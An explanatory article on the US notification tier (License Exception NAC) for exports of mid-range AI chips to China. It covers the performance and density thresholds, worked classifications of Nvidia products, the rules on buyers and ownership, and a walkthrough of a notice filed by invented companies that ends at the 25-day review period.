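# The US export notification tier for mid-range AI chips (License Exception NAC)

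## What is the notification tier, and why was it created?

In October 2023 the US Department of Commerce sorted advanced AI chips into three groups according to how much control it wanted over their sale to China. The strongest data center chips needed a license, which the government expected to refuse. Exporters could ship the middle group, called the notification tier, without a license if they first told the government about the sale and waited up to 25 days for an answer. The weakest chips required neither a license nor notice. The legal basis for the notification tier is License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), at section 740.8 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

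The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on commercial goods, is responsible for the tier. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the tier is hard to understand without a few of their terms.

### Licenses, exceptions and destinations

The Commerce Control List, which is part of the EAR, gives each kind of controlled item a code. Advanced chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. The more powerful chips fall under 3A090.a and the less powerful ones under 3A090.b.

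Whether a shipment needs permission under the EAR depends on the item's code, the destination, the buyer and the use. Permission takes two forms. A license is a specific permission that BIS grants on application. A license exception is a standing permission that lets any exporter who meets the stated conditions ship an item that would otherwise need a license.

The EAR also distinguish three kinds of movement. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and a transfer (in-country) changes an item's user or use within one foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interprets transfers broadly. When a company argued that sending equipment out for repair should not count as one, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that created NAC, that repair shops, warehouses and firms that destroy the item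 are all new end users, but a technician who visits the owner's premises is not. The notification tier covered only exports and reexports, so once a chip had lawfully reached China, its owner could pass it to another Chinese company without a second notice, unless some other control on the new user or use prevented it.

US export rules sort destinations into lettered groups. Country Group D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately. The chip controls do not apply to countries that also belong to the friendlier groups A:5 or A:6, such as Israel and Cyprus. D:5 also includes Russia and Iran, but exporters could not use NAC to sell there. BIS noted in its *Implementation of Additional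 Export Controls* (2024), which corrected the 2023 rule, that separate embargo provisions remove eligibility for Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba and Syria.

A Chinese company can avoid export controls based on lists of countries by buying through a subsidiary in Germany or Vietnam. BIS had seen press reports of Chinese firms doing this, so in October 2023 it began requiring a license for sales of controlled chips anywhere in the world if a party to the deal, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, BIS had never before used a customer's headquarters to stop circumvention.

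How this applied to the notification tier was unclear at first. CSET read the 2023 rule as allowing a high-end gaming chip to go to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam without a license or notice. BIS ruled out that reading in its 2024 corrections, stating that notice was required for any company with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company itself was located. BIS presented the change as a clarification. The corrections also split the exception in two. NAC continued to cover transactions that required notice, while a new License Exception Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) covered those that did not, such as a sale to a locally owned firm in a D:1 country or a resale inside China.

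### Measuring a chip

BIS sorts chips with two numbers. The first, total processing performance (TPP), measures how much arithmetic a chip can do:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips usually run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts 8-bit and 16-bit speeds on one scale. According to CSET, an exporter calculates the figure for every bit length the chip supports and uses the highest.

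The second number is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area, in square millimeters

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count toward the area, which in practice means dies made with processes of about 16 nanometers or below. A Commerce official said at a public briefing in November 2023 that cache memory on the logic die counts, but separate stacks of memory beside it do not.

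Suppose a chip performs 200 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 300 trillion 8-bit ones. Its TPP is the higher of 200 × 16 = 3,200 and 300 × 8 = 2,400, which is 3,200. If its logic die measures 800 square millimeters, its performance density is 3,200 ÷ 800 = 4. Adding 400 square millimeters of stacked memory would not change either number. If this were a data-center chip, it would have fallen into the notification tier.

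BIS said it added the density measure because, under a limit on TPP alone, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. Suppose the manufacturer cuts the design in half and sells two smaller chips. Each has a TPP of 1,600, but its density is still 4, so both stay in the tier. Density is also a rough sign of how modern a chip is, since an older design needs more silicon for the same output. But BIS kept a minimum TPP below which density does not matter, so a manufacturer could have escaped the tier by cutting the design into quarters. Putting the pieces back together on one circuit board would not avoid the rule, though. CSET notes that the calculation covers everything on the board, so two of the original chips mounted together would count as a single item with a TPP of 6,400.

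### From one line to three outcomes

BIS first imposed specific controls on AI chips in a rule dated October 7, 2022. The rule added a control-list entry with one performance limit, 4,800 on a scale almost identical to TPP, and one limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Under that entry, a chip needed a license for China or Macau only if it reached both limits, and there was no intermediate tier.

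Two weaknesses in the 2022 rule showed up within a year. Companies told BIS that the performance measure was ambiguous because neither the rule nor the industry had an agreed definition of an "operation," and BIS acknowledged this. More seriously, chip designers could comply by slowing the interconnect without reducing processing power, as Nvidia did with products for the Chinese market. BIS concluded that some of the chips the rule had missed offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

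The replacement came out on October 17, 2023 and took effect a month later. BIS replaced the interconnect test with two others: the chip's performance density and whether its maker had designed or marketed it for data centers. (In one reply to a commenter in the preamble, BIS says it kept the interconnect test, but the new control text has no such test, and the *BIS updated public information page on export controls* (2022), which the bureau extended to cover the 2023 rules, confirms the removal.) According to CSET, BIS combined the two because officials wanted a much lower performance threshold to catch weaker data-center chips, and a lower threshold alone would also have covered gaming cards and discontinued products. BIS also extended the license requirement from China and Macau to 43 more countries.

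With the 2024 corrections included, the outcomes were these:

| Chip | To Macau or a D:5 country such as China | To other D:1 or D:4 countries | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest data-center chips | License, with a presumption of denial | License, with a presumption of approval | Neither license nor notice |
| Notification tier | Notice | Neither license nor notice | Neither license nor notice |
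| Weaker chips | Neither license nor notice | Neither license nor notice | Neither license nor notice |

The first column also applied to any buyer with a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer itself was located. Other controls, such as the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of named companies, could still require a license for any of these chips.

In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that it never enforced. Section 740.8 remained in place. CustomsMobile, a website that mirrors the federal code, still listed both NAC and ACA in March 2026, and BIS was still publishing guidance on how to file in August 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and amended the part of the EAR that contains the license exceptions.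 According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this restored the earlier license requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and removed several exceptions that the Diffusion Rule had introduced. NAC is older than the Diffusion Rule, and BIS mentions no change to it in the summary that opens the 2026 document. But that summary is weak evidence for the exact wording of section 740.8, so anyone planning a shipment would need the amended text.

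### Did these chips need a license?

Chips in the notification tier legally required a license, because the license requirement in the 2023 rule applied to all of entry 3A090, including the paragraph covering less powerful chips. NAC lifted that requirement for a particular sale once the exporter had notified BIS and BIS had cleared it. Under the version of BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* current in November 2024, BIS would either confirm that the exporter could use the exception or state that the exporter had to apply for a license.

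An exporter who shipped a tier chip to China without giving notice had not met the conditions of the exception, so the underlying license requirement still applied. The offense was therefore an unlicensed export, which was much more serious than a missing form.

CSET's early account called the arrangement an "expedited license," which was wrong because BIS issued no license under NAC. But the phrase does suggest that officials could stop the sale, which "notification" obscures. A duty to notify usually means that one party informs another and then proceeds.

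### The government's stated reasons

BIS explained the purpose of NAC notices most plainly when it asked the White House budget office for permission to collect them. US agencies need that office's clearance to collect information from the public, and the notices were a new collection. On October 12, 2023, five days before BIS released the rule, one of its office directors requested clearance on an emergency basis. In *Request for OMB Emergency Review and Approval of Information Collection 0694-0088*, Albanese (2023) wrote that the notices would give BIS and its partner agencies the opportunity "to evaluate the national security risk" of chips in this range. The exception would also help the wider controls run efficiently and "not unnecessarily burden" exporters. It would give the government additional oversight through a "prior notification and approval process," a phrase that describes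 the exception more candidly than its name does.

A notice with a 25-day limit is a light burden compared with a full license application. But for many of these chips, BIS was creating the license requirement in the same rule. High-end gaming cards with slow interconnects and data-center chips with a TPP below 4,800 had not needed a license under the 2022 rule. Exporters of those that fell into the new tier now had to file a notice and wait. Albanese was also writing to an office whose job includes limiting federal paperwork, which was a reason to stress how little the scheme would require. The memorandum described notice only for China and Macau, while the final rule applied it to Macau and all of D:5.

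In the preamble to the rule, BIS restates the purpose of evaluating risk and explains why it created a tier. It feared that advanced AI models would help China design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and speed up military planning and decisions. The most powerful data-center chips concerned BIS most, so it required a license for them. The chips in the tier were less powerful, but BIS believed that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use them to train large AI systems.

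That danger depends on who is buying the chips and how many, which a notice filed before each new sale could show but a chip's specifications can't. BIS's information page lists a related benefit among those of the rule, which is that notices would provide information about less advanced chips and so improve understanding of transactions.

The preamble is less clear about what kind of chip BIS had in mind. The heading over its account of NAC refers to "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). That fits the gaming cards well enough, but not 3A090.b, which BIS describes in the next paragraph as covering chips designed or marketed for data centers. BIS was also unsure that it had covered the right chips, and asked the public how to refine the criteria to exclude chips of no use for large-scale AI training.

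BIS also did not explain in that account what would lead officials to object to a sale. Soon after the rule came out, CSET observed that the standard of review was unknown. BIS gave the closest thing to a hint in April 2024, when it revised the license policy for a related set of controls on end uses. It called the chips eligible for NAC "less sensitive" and set case-by-case review for them, instead of the presumption of denial that applied to the strongest data-center chips.

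## Which chips fell into the tier?

Two groups of chips were eligible for NAC. One was mid-range data-center chips, which fall under entry 3A090.b. The other was powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as high-end gaming cards. The best-known examples are graphics processors (GPUs), but the entry also covers other AI accelerators, reprogrammable chips and chips designed for a single application.

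BIS set the tier's boundaries in October 2023 and restated them in January 2025 in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The last two columns of the table show the treatment of a sale to China.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density | Data-center chip | Any other chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any | License | Notice |
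| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License | Notice if TPP is 4,800 or more, otherwise nothing |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice | Nothing |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice if TPP is under 4,800, otherwise license | Notice if TPP is 4,800 or more, otherwise nothing |

Whether a data-center chip fell into the tier depended on its TPP and density. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 needed neither a license nor notice, whatever its density. From 1,600 to just under 2,400, the notice requirement began at a density of 3.2 and the license requirement at 5.92. From 2,400 to just under 4,800, the notice threshold dropped to 1.6, while the license threshold stayed at 5.92. At 4,800 and above, every data-center chip needed a license.

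A data-center chip with a TPP of 6,000 and a density of 4 needed a license, even though it appears to meet the second test in 3A090.b, which has no upper limit on TPP. The chip also met 3A090.a, and section 740.8 in BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* excludes data-center chips that meet 3A090.a from the exception.

For chips not designed or marketed for data centers, only TPP mattered. A note to the control list exempts those with a TPP below 4,800, whatever their performance density. At 4,800 and above, the exporter had to give notice. This part of the tier had no upper limit, so a gaming card with a TPP of 20,000 would have been as eligible as one with 5,000.

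### Counting die area

For a given TPP, each density limit is also a limit on die area, and larger chips faced lighter controls. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 needed a license if its logic dies covered 337 square millimeters or less, notice if they covered 338 to 625, and neither if they covered more than 625.

At a TPP of 2,400, a chip would need more than 1,500 square millimeters of logic to fall below a density of 1.6. The die in Nvidia's A100, a very large one, covers 826 square millimeters. Manufacturing equipment limits the size of a single die, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming, et al., 2026) gives this as the reason Nvidia moved to two dies for its Blackwell generation in 2024. For a data-center chip with one die, 2,400 was therefore in effect the most processing power a company could sell to China without notifying BIS.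 A chip with several dies in one package could go slightly higher.

Because so much depended on area, companies wanted to know which silicon counted toward it. BIS answered in December 2023 in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"*. It confirmed that fast memory (SRAM) built into a logic die counts, but separate memory stacks do not because they are not logic. Many packages now combine several small dies, called chiplets, and the exporter leaves out any chiplets with older, planar transistors. When a manufacturer stacks logic dies, the area of every level counts.

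Suppose a data-center package has a TPP of 2,200, all from one modern die of 350 square millimeters. A second die of 150 square millimeters handles communication with the rest of the computer.

- If the second die uses planar transistors, only the first counts. The density is 2,200 ÷ 350 = 6.29, and the package needs a license.
- If the manufacturer makes the second die on a newer, non-planar process, both count. The density is 2,200 ÷ 500 = 4.4, and the package needs only notice.
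- If the manufacturer also stacks another 200 square millimeters of logic on top, without adding to the TPP, the density is 2,200 ÷ 700 = 3.14. The package then needs neither.

The chip computes at the same speed in all three versions. The cost of extra silicon limits how far a designer would go to exploit this. The FAQ also leaves open how to treat separate dies made entirely of SRAM. By BIS's reasoning about memory, they should not count, although the same circuits would count if they were on the logic die. BIS invited companies to submit specific examples of stacked designs.

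### Six chips worked through

A manufacturer's datasheet gives most of the figures needed for the calculation. Datasheets usually count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as BIS does, so an exporter can use the advertised speed without converting it, unless that speed assumes sparsity. Recent Nvidia chips can skip part of the work when at least two of every four numbers are zero, which doubles the advertised speed, but BIS counts only the "dense" speed, without this shortcut. Die area is often missing from the datasheet, and for Nvidia's chips it comes from the company's papers on its chip designs.

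It is also somewhat unclear which of a chip's processing units count toward its TPP. A GPU contains general-purpose cores as well as tensor cores, the units that do the matrix arithmetic for AI. BIS's definition adds TPP across all the processing units on a chip, but CSET and Del Sozzo and colleagues both use the highest peak figure, which usually comes from the tensor cores alone. The results below for six Nvidia products use that method, and none is an official classification.

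**A30.** This data-center chip performs 165 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 165 × 16 = 2,640. Its die covers 826 square millimeters, giving a density of about 3.2. The A30 fell into the tier because its TPP is above 2,400 and its density is well above the 1.6 required at that TPP. It uses the same die design as the A100, which has a TPP of 4,992 and needed a license, but with part of the circuitry switched off. The switched-off area still counts as die area when density is calculated, so disabling circuits lowers both TPP and density.

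**L40.** Nvidia lists 362 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second for this data-center chip. Its TPP is 362 × 8 = 2,896 and its die covers about 609 square millimeters, so its density is 4.76. It met both tests in 3A090.b, so exporting it required notice.

**L4.** This small data-center card has an advertised 8-bit speed of 485 trillion operations a second with sparsity, or 242.5 trillion without. Its TPP is 242.5 × 8 = 1,940, well below the L40's. But its die covers only about 295 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 6.59. Because of that density, the L4 needed a license, a stricter control than the more powerful L40 faced.

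The **A10**, an older data-center chip, performs 125 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,000. Its die covers about 628 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of 3.18 (2,000 ÷ 628). That is just under the 3.2 threshold, so the A10 needed neither a license nor a notice. With a die about three square millimeters smaller, it would have been in the tier. It would also be in the tier if an exporter counted its general-purpose cores as well as its tensor cores.

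Nvidia sells the **RTX 4090** for gaming. It performs 660.6 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 5,285. That exceeds 4,800, so exporting the card required notice. Its density is 8.69, but density doesn't affect whether a gaming card falls in the tier. CSET uses the RTX 4090 as its example of a chip in the tier.

The **RTX 4080**, the next card down in the same generation, performs about 390 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 3,119. That is below the 4,800 threshold, so it needed neither a notification nor a license.

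| Chip | Sold for data centers? | TPP | Logic die area (mm²) | Density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | Yes | 2,000 | 628 | 3.18 | Nothing |
| A30 | Yes | 2,640 | 826 | 3.20 | Notice |
| L40 | Yes | 2,896 | 609 | 4.76 | Notice |
| L4 | Yes | 1,940 | 295 | 6.59 | License |
| RTX 4080 | No | 3,119 | 379 | 8.24 | Nothing |
| RTX 4090 | No | 5,285 | 609 | 8.69 | Notice |

A chip's classification can also change during production. CSET points out that manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, so a bare die may have a higher TPP than the finished product. But when a package combines several dies, each die has a lower TPP than the whole package.

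### "Designed or marketed" for data centers

The RTX 4080 has 60 percent more TPP than the L4 and a higher performance density. Nvidia could sell the RTX 4080 freely in China but needed a license for the L4, because it markets the RTX 4080 for gaming and the L4 for data centers. If Nvidia had marketed the RTX 4080 for data centers, its performance density of 8.24 would have put it in the license group. Chips like this one faced either no control or the strictest control, depending on how they were marketed, and did not fall into the notification tier in either case.

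Chips with the same die design, such as the L40 and the RTX 4090, can carry different labels. CSET says that BIS and compliance lawyers look at whether the designer gave the chip features specific to data centers, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and whether the designer's public materials, such as press releases and datasheets, promote the chip for data centers. Either is enough, because the legal phrase is "designed or marketed." A company could therefore bring a gaming card under the data-center controls by promoting it for data centers in a press release.

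Both signs depend on what the designer did, not on what the buyer plans to do. Gaming cards therefore don't count as data-center chips even if a Chinese company fills a server hall with them. For cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more, the notice let officials review the buyer and the intended use. An order of 10,000 RTX 4080s would have required no notice, although the EAR's separate controls on end uses and end users still applied. CSET explains the distinction as a way to avoid controlling chips that companies could not easily use in data centers to train large AI systems. That reasoning makes more sense for a single card in a home computer than for a bulk order.

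Many chips are made for engineering workstations, cars or telephone networks rather than for gamers or data centers. In its December 2023 guidance, BIS told exporters to submit a datasheet showing whether the item was for "datacenter or consumer use," two categories that don't cover these chips. The BIS text of section 740.8 in effect in November 2024 drops the word "consumer" and requires documents on how the item is designed and marketed, particularly whether it is for data centers. This wording fits the control list better. A workstation card belongs with the gaming cards unless its maker also designed or marketed it for data centers. If the maker recommends it for both workstations and data centers, it falls in the data-center group.

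Classifying chips was harder for factories, since they often make chips that another company designed. BIS found that a designer might misstate a chip's performance, that contracts could prevent the factory from analyzing the design file, and that performance was difficult to judge from the file anyway. In January 2025 it therefore required factories and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometer process or below, or with non-planar transistors, was a 3A090.a chip for data centers. While the presumption stood, they could not use NAC for that chip, even if its actual performance put it in 3A090.b.

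A factory or packaging company could overcome the presumption in three ways:

- A chip designer that BIS had approved, or that met its criteria for authorization, could attest to the TPP and density.
- A factory that packaged the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, could attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list could attest to the same transistor count.

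For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was to rise to 35 billion transistors for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. A factory can check a chip's transistor count more easily than its TPP, because it can multiply the die's area by the transistor density of its own process. The presumption applied only to factories and packaging companies, so a designer such as Nvidia could go on classifying its products from their actual figures. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule of November 2026 narrowed the options for chips from designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

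### Servers and other products

The tier also applied to products containing mid-range chips. Entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip meeting the limits in 3A090, and NAC was available for them on the same terms. For example, a server with L40s needed notice, and a server with A100s needed a license.

The text of NAC mentioned products containing the less powerful chips, but BIS had left the control list paragraph for them, 4A090.b, blank by mistake. In December 2023 BIS told exporters to check these products against the NAC requirements anyway, and in April 2024 it added the missing paragraph.

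Many products that contain AI chips have a different code because of another feature. A server that encrypts data may fall under 5A002, the entry for encryption equipment, and some high-performance computers fall under 4A003. The 2022 rule handled these products with a catch-all phrase covering any other listed item that met the performance limits. In 2023 BIS replaced the phrase with a ".z" paragraph in each of nine entries, which cover certain other chips, computers, and encryption and information-security products, including software. A 5A002 product that contains an L40 becomes a 5A002.z product, and its exporter could use NAC.

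The .z paragraphs unintentionally loosened controls on some products. When BIS created them, it removed several older controls on the same products, leaving only the new AI-chip control. BIS gave the example of a computer under 4A003, which had needed a license for every country except Canada. If it contained a 3A090 chip, it needed one only for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS restored the older controls in April 2024, partly to prevent anyone from adding a chip to a product just to make it eligible for NAC or ACA. It also clarified that encryption products had to meet the conditions of the encryption exception as well as those of NAC.

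The exclusion for weaker gaming chips also covers the products that contain them. By January 2025 the control list had a note about chips that fall outside 3A090 because they are not for data centers. Under that note, such a chip does not bring the product containing it into 4A090 or a .z paragraph. A desktop computer with an RTX 4080 is therefore outside the chip controls, while one with an RTX 4090 was in the tier.

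The TPP calculation covers a whole circuit board but, on CSET's reading, nothing larger, so an exporter would not add together separate cards in one server. Eight A10 cards have a combined TPP of 16,000, more than three times that of an A100, but a server holding all eight would fall outside 3A090 because each card does.

### Surveys of the market, and the list BIS did not publish

The broadest attempt to sort products came from CSET, which analyzed more than 100 relevant chips soon after the October 2023 rule. For each chip, its researchers looked up TPP, density and whether the maker had designed or marketed it for data centers, and linked their sources. They published a selection as an interactive table, which sorts chips into those that need a regular license, those eligible for NAC and those under no control. Their standard example of a chip that needs a regular license is Nvidia's H100,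 a top data-center chip, and their example for NAC is the RTX 4090. They could not calculate density for some chips because they could not find the die area. This matters most for data-center chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, where density determines the group, and does not affect how gaming cards are sorted.

Del Sozzo and colleagues later applied the thresholds to a more uniform set, 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from the mid-2000s through 2025. None released before 2019 met the criteria of either the 2022 rule or the rules in force in 2025, while most released from 2020 onward met the criteria of at least one. By their account, the later controls limited exportable performance to a level that Nvidia had passed in 2020. They also note that the thresholds don't account for the size and speed of a chip's external memory, both of which are important for AI. A chip could therefore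 stay below the thresholds and still be valuable for work that depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

Their main result is that the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules. This figure treats chips in the notification tier as unavailable for export. They name the H20, L20 and L2, which Nvidia designed mainly for export, as the strongest chips it could sell, although the L40 has a higher TPP than any of the three and was eligible for NAC. The figure is therefore fair for what buyers could get without BIS's involvement, but it overstates the gap for any buyer whose supplier filed a notice and received clearance.

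BIS never published an official list of chips eligible for NAC, which would have made such surveys unnecessary. In December 2023 someone asked whether it would publish one to make the process less burdensome. BIS replied that it did not intend to do so "at this time," because its review also considered end users, end uses and volume.

That is a good reason not to publish a list of chips that BIS would always clear, but a weaker reason not to publish the technical classification. A list could have said which chips were eligible and warned that clearance still depended on the buyer and the quantity. BIS also seems to have had the data. In the same document, it said that sellers who did not know a chip's density could authorize officials to ask the manufacturer, but that this would usually be unnecessary because BIS "will probably have this information." A list would have needed regular updates,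 and a new marketing campaign could have made an entry wrong, but BIS raised neither objection.

Without a list, each exporter had to classify its own products, and a reseller might have to do so without the manufacturer's design data. One commenter on the 2022 rule had warned BIS that firms without export-control expertise would either break the rules unknowingly or "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. BIS disagreed that the rules were so complex, but said it had simplified the calculations in 3A090. A distributor selling A10s, three square millimeters from the boundary, could still reasonably have wanted confirmation. CSET's table could not provide it, because CSET warned that the table was not a compliance tool and advised sellers to consult a lawyer.

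## How did a notification work, from filing to shipment or refusal?

Suppose that in August 2024 two invented companies agreed on a sale of Nvidia L40 cards. The seller was Ridgeway Systems, a computer dealer in Oregon, and the buyer was Lanting Imaging, a company in Chengdu that analyzes medical scans. Lanting wanted 150 cards right away and expected to need 400 over the following year, at $8,000 each. The L40 was a data-center product in the notification tier, with a TPP of 2,896 and a performance density of 4.76. Ridgeway could therefore ship without a license if it notified BIS first and BIS cleared the sale.

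The date matters because BIS has revised section 740.8 more than once. Ridgeway's sale would have come under the version of April 4, 2024, which BIS still listed as current that November. The AI Diffusion Rule changed NAC and ACA again in January 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The basic steps lasted longer, with the same form, limits on the parties and tracking system appearing in *License exceptions*, the filing guidance that BIS was still publishing in August 2026.

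### Which buyers triggered notice

Ridgeway had to give notice because the cards were going to China. The duty applied to sales to every buyer in Macau or a D:5 country, even one owned by an American company, so Lanting's ownership didn't matter. A sale to Cambodia, a D:5 country that Albanese's memorandum had left out, also needed notice.

For buyers elsewhere, the answer depended on who owned them:

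| Buyer of the L40 cards | Authorization in late 2024 | Customs code |
|---|---|---|
| Any company in China | NAC, with notice | C67 |
| Chinese-owned company in Vietnam | NAC, with notice | C67 |
| Chinese-owned company in Germany | NAC, with notice | C67 |
| Vietnamese-owned company in Vietnam | ACA, without notice | C68 |
| German-owned company in Germany | No exception needed | Neither |

Shipping L40s to Germany did not normally require a license, but selling them to a Chinese company's German subsidiary did, because an end-user control in section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR applied based on where the buyer was headquartered. NAC normally could not override license requirements in part 744, so BIS wrote an exemption for this requirement into section 740.8. Without it, a subsidiary in Munich would have needed a license for cards that its parent in Beijing could buy after a notification.

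According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the headquarters rule originally covered both 3A090.a and 3A090.b, and the AI Diffusion Rule later moved the part about the more powerful items to another section. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not be sure how much of the headquarters rule still applied. BIS settled the point in guidance issued on May 31, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the 2023 requirement still applied to these subsidiaries wherever they were. Exporters were to keep applying for licenses for such sales, though Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg add that they did not need to if a license exception was available.

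### The April 2024 split

Until April 2024, Ridgeway would have used NAC both for the sale to Lanting and for a sale to a Vietnamese-owned company in Hanoi, although only the first required notice. The name of the exception on a shipping document therefore did not show whether BIS had reviewed the sale. One question in BIS's December 2023 FAQ began with the observation that NAC "sometimes" required a notification.

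On March 22, 2024, the Census Bureau, which collects US trade data, announced separate customs codes for shipments that needed notice (C67) and those that did not (C68) in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C67 ((NAC) (Notification required)) and C68 (NAC)* (2024). Both codes carried the name NAC. Two weeks later, BIS moved the sales without notice to the new exception, ACA. C68 kept its old name until August 22, when *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* (2024) renamed it and changed what exporters had to enter from "NAC" to "ACA."

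In the same rule, BIS clarified parts of the procedure, including repeat shipments, commercial samples and the technical data a notice had to contain, according to Export Compliance Daily's trade-press report *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024).

The rules were unclear about resales within a country to Chinese-owned buyers, such as if the company in Hanoi bought cards under ACA and then resold ten of them to a Chinese-owned neighbor. Section 740.8 excluded Chinese-owned buyers from the part of ACA that covered Vietnam, and it mentioned only exports and reexports under NAC, not transfers within a country. Read alone, it seemed to leave the reseller with no exception. The Census Bureau's August notice, however, listed transfers to companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country among those that ACA covered, without limiting where the companies were located.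 Under the general rules in BIS's *Part 740*, any exception that authorizes reexports also authorizes transfers within a country on the same conditions. On that reading, the reseller could use NAC but had to notify BIS first. This third reading is the most convincing because a general rule in the EAR carries more legal weight than a customs notice, and following it would also have been the safest course for the reseller.

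### Sales that NAC could not cover

Before filing, Ridgeway had to check whether anything other than the chip itself required a license. NAC was unavailable if part 744 of the EAR, which restricts particular buyers and uses, or part 746, which contains the embargoes, imposed its own license requirement (apart from the headquarters rule for places like Germany). A notice would have been useless, for example, if Lanting had been on the Entity List or if Ridgeway had known that Lanting would put the cards into a supercomputer covered by section 744.23.

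A seller also can't use NAC, or any other license exception, if any party to the deal is on the Unverified List, which names companies whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to confirm. If an item bound for Hong Kong also has a national security control, as some encryption equipment does, the exporter must first obtain a copy of the buyer's Hong Kong import license or a written statement from the Hong Kong government that the buyer doesn't need one. High-bandwidth memory, which BIS later added to the control list as 3A090.c, is not eligible for NAC.

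An exporter that uses any license exception certifies that it has met all the conditions. It remained responsible for meeting them even after BIS cleared the shipment. If Ridgeway had known about a forbidden use and left it out of the notice, a confirmation from BIS would not have made the shipment lawful.

### Filling in the form

Companies filed NAC notices on ordinary license applications, not on a separate form. Ridgeway would have logged in to SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system, opened an export license application and typed "NAC" in Block 9, the space for a special purpose. A company sending the cards from Singapore would have opened a reexport license application instead.

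In its December 2023 FAQ, BIS listed what the notice had to contain. For the sale to Lanting, Ridgeway would have provided:

- its own name and a contact person
- a description of the cards, with the model number
- the TPP of 2,896 and the performance density of 4.76
- Nvidia's datasheet, or another document showing how Nvidia designed and marketed the product
- the names of the purchaser, the end user and everyone due to receive the cards
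- the volume and value, which were 400 cards and $3.2 million
- the expected end use, which was analyzing medical scans

The technical items let BIS check that the product was in the tier. Officials needed the other items, which didn't affect eligibility under the chip limits, to judge the sale.

Each notice could name only one ultimate consignee, meaning the final recipient abroad, and one end user. If Ridgeway had also named a hospital in Shanghai as an end user, BIS would have returned the notice without action, and Ridgeway would have had to file two new notices. A notice could cover up to six items, the same limit as for a product classification request to BIS, but BIS recommended one model per notice.

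BIS did not allow a distributor to be a party to the notice. The notice could list intermediate consignees, who receive goods along the way, but the exporter had to know the company at the end of the chain. This was easy enough for 400 data-center cards going to one company, but it suited gaming cards badly. A company selling RTX 4090s in China would normally ship them in bulk to distributors, who sell to shops, who sell to people the exporter doesn't know. Under NAC, the exporter would have had to identify each of those people, file a notice for each one and wait up to 25 days. The card was eligible on its specifications, but it is hard to see how ordinary retail sales could have worked under these rules.

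Lanting did not have to notify BIS if it later resold cards inside China, but under ACA it did need a written purchase order from the new buyer. (If Ridgeway had known of such a plan when it filed, Lanting would not have been the real end user and the notice would have been false.)

The limits on parties and items come from the FAQ and the filing guidance, not from section 740.8. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), a law firm's analysis of the FAQ, points out that BIS's FAQs are not binding and advises companies to confirm an answer with BIS before relying on it. Whether the limits were binding probably made little practical difference here, since BIS ran the filing system and could send back any notice that broke them.

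The regulation required a written purchase order only before shipment, so Ridgeway could file based on Lanting's forecast of 400 cards while holding an order for just 150. Commercial samples needed no purchase order but could still need a notice.

### The 25 days

Say Ridgeway submitted the notice on Friday, September 6, 2024, and SNAP-R registered it on Monday, September 9. The regulation required notice at least 25 calendar days before export. BIS counted its own 25 days from registration, so day 25 was Friday, October 4.

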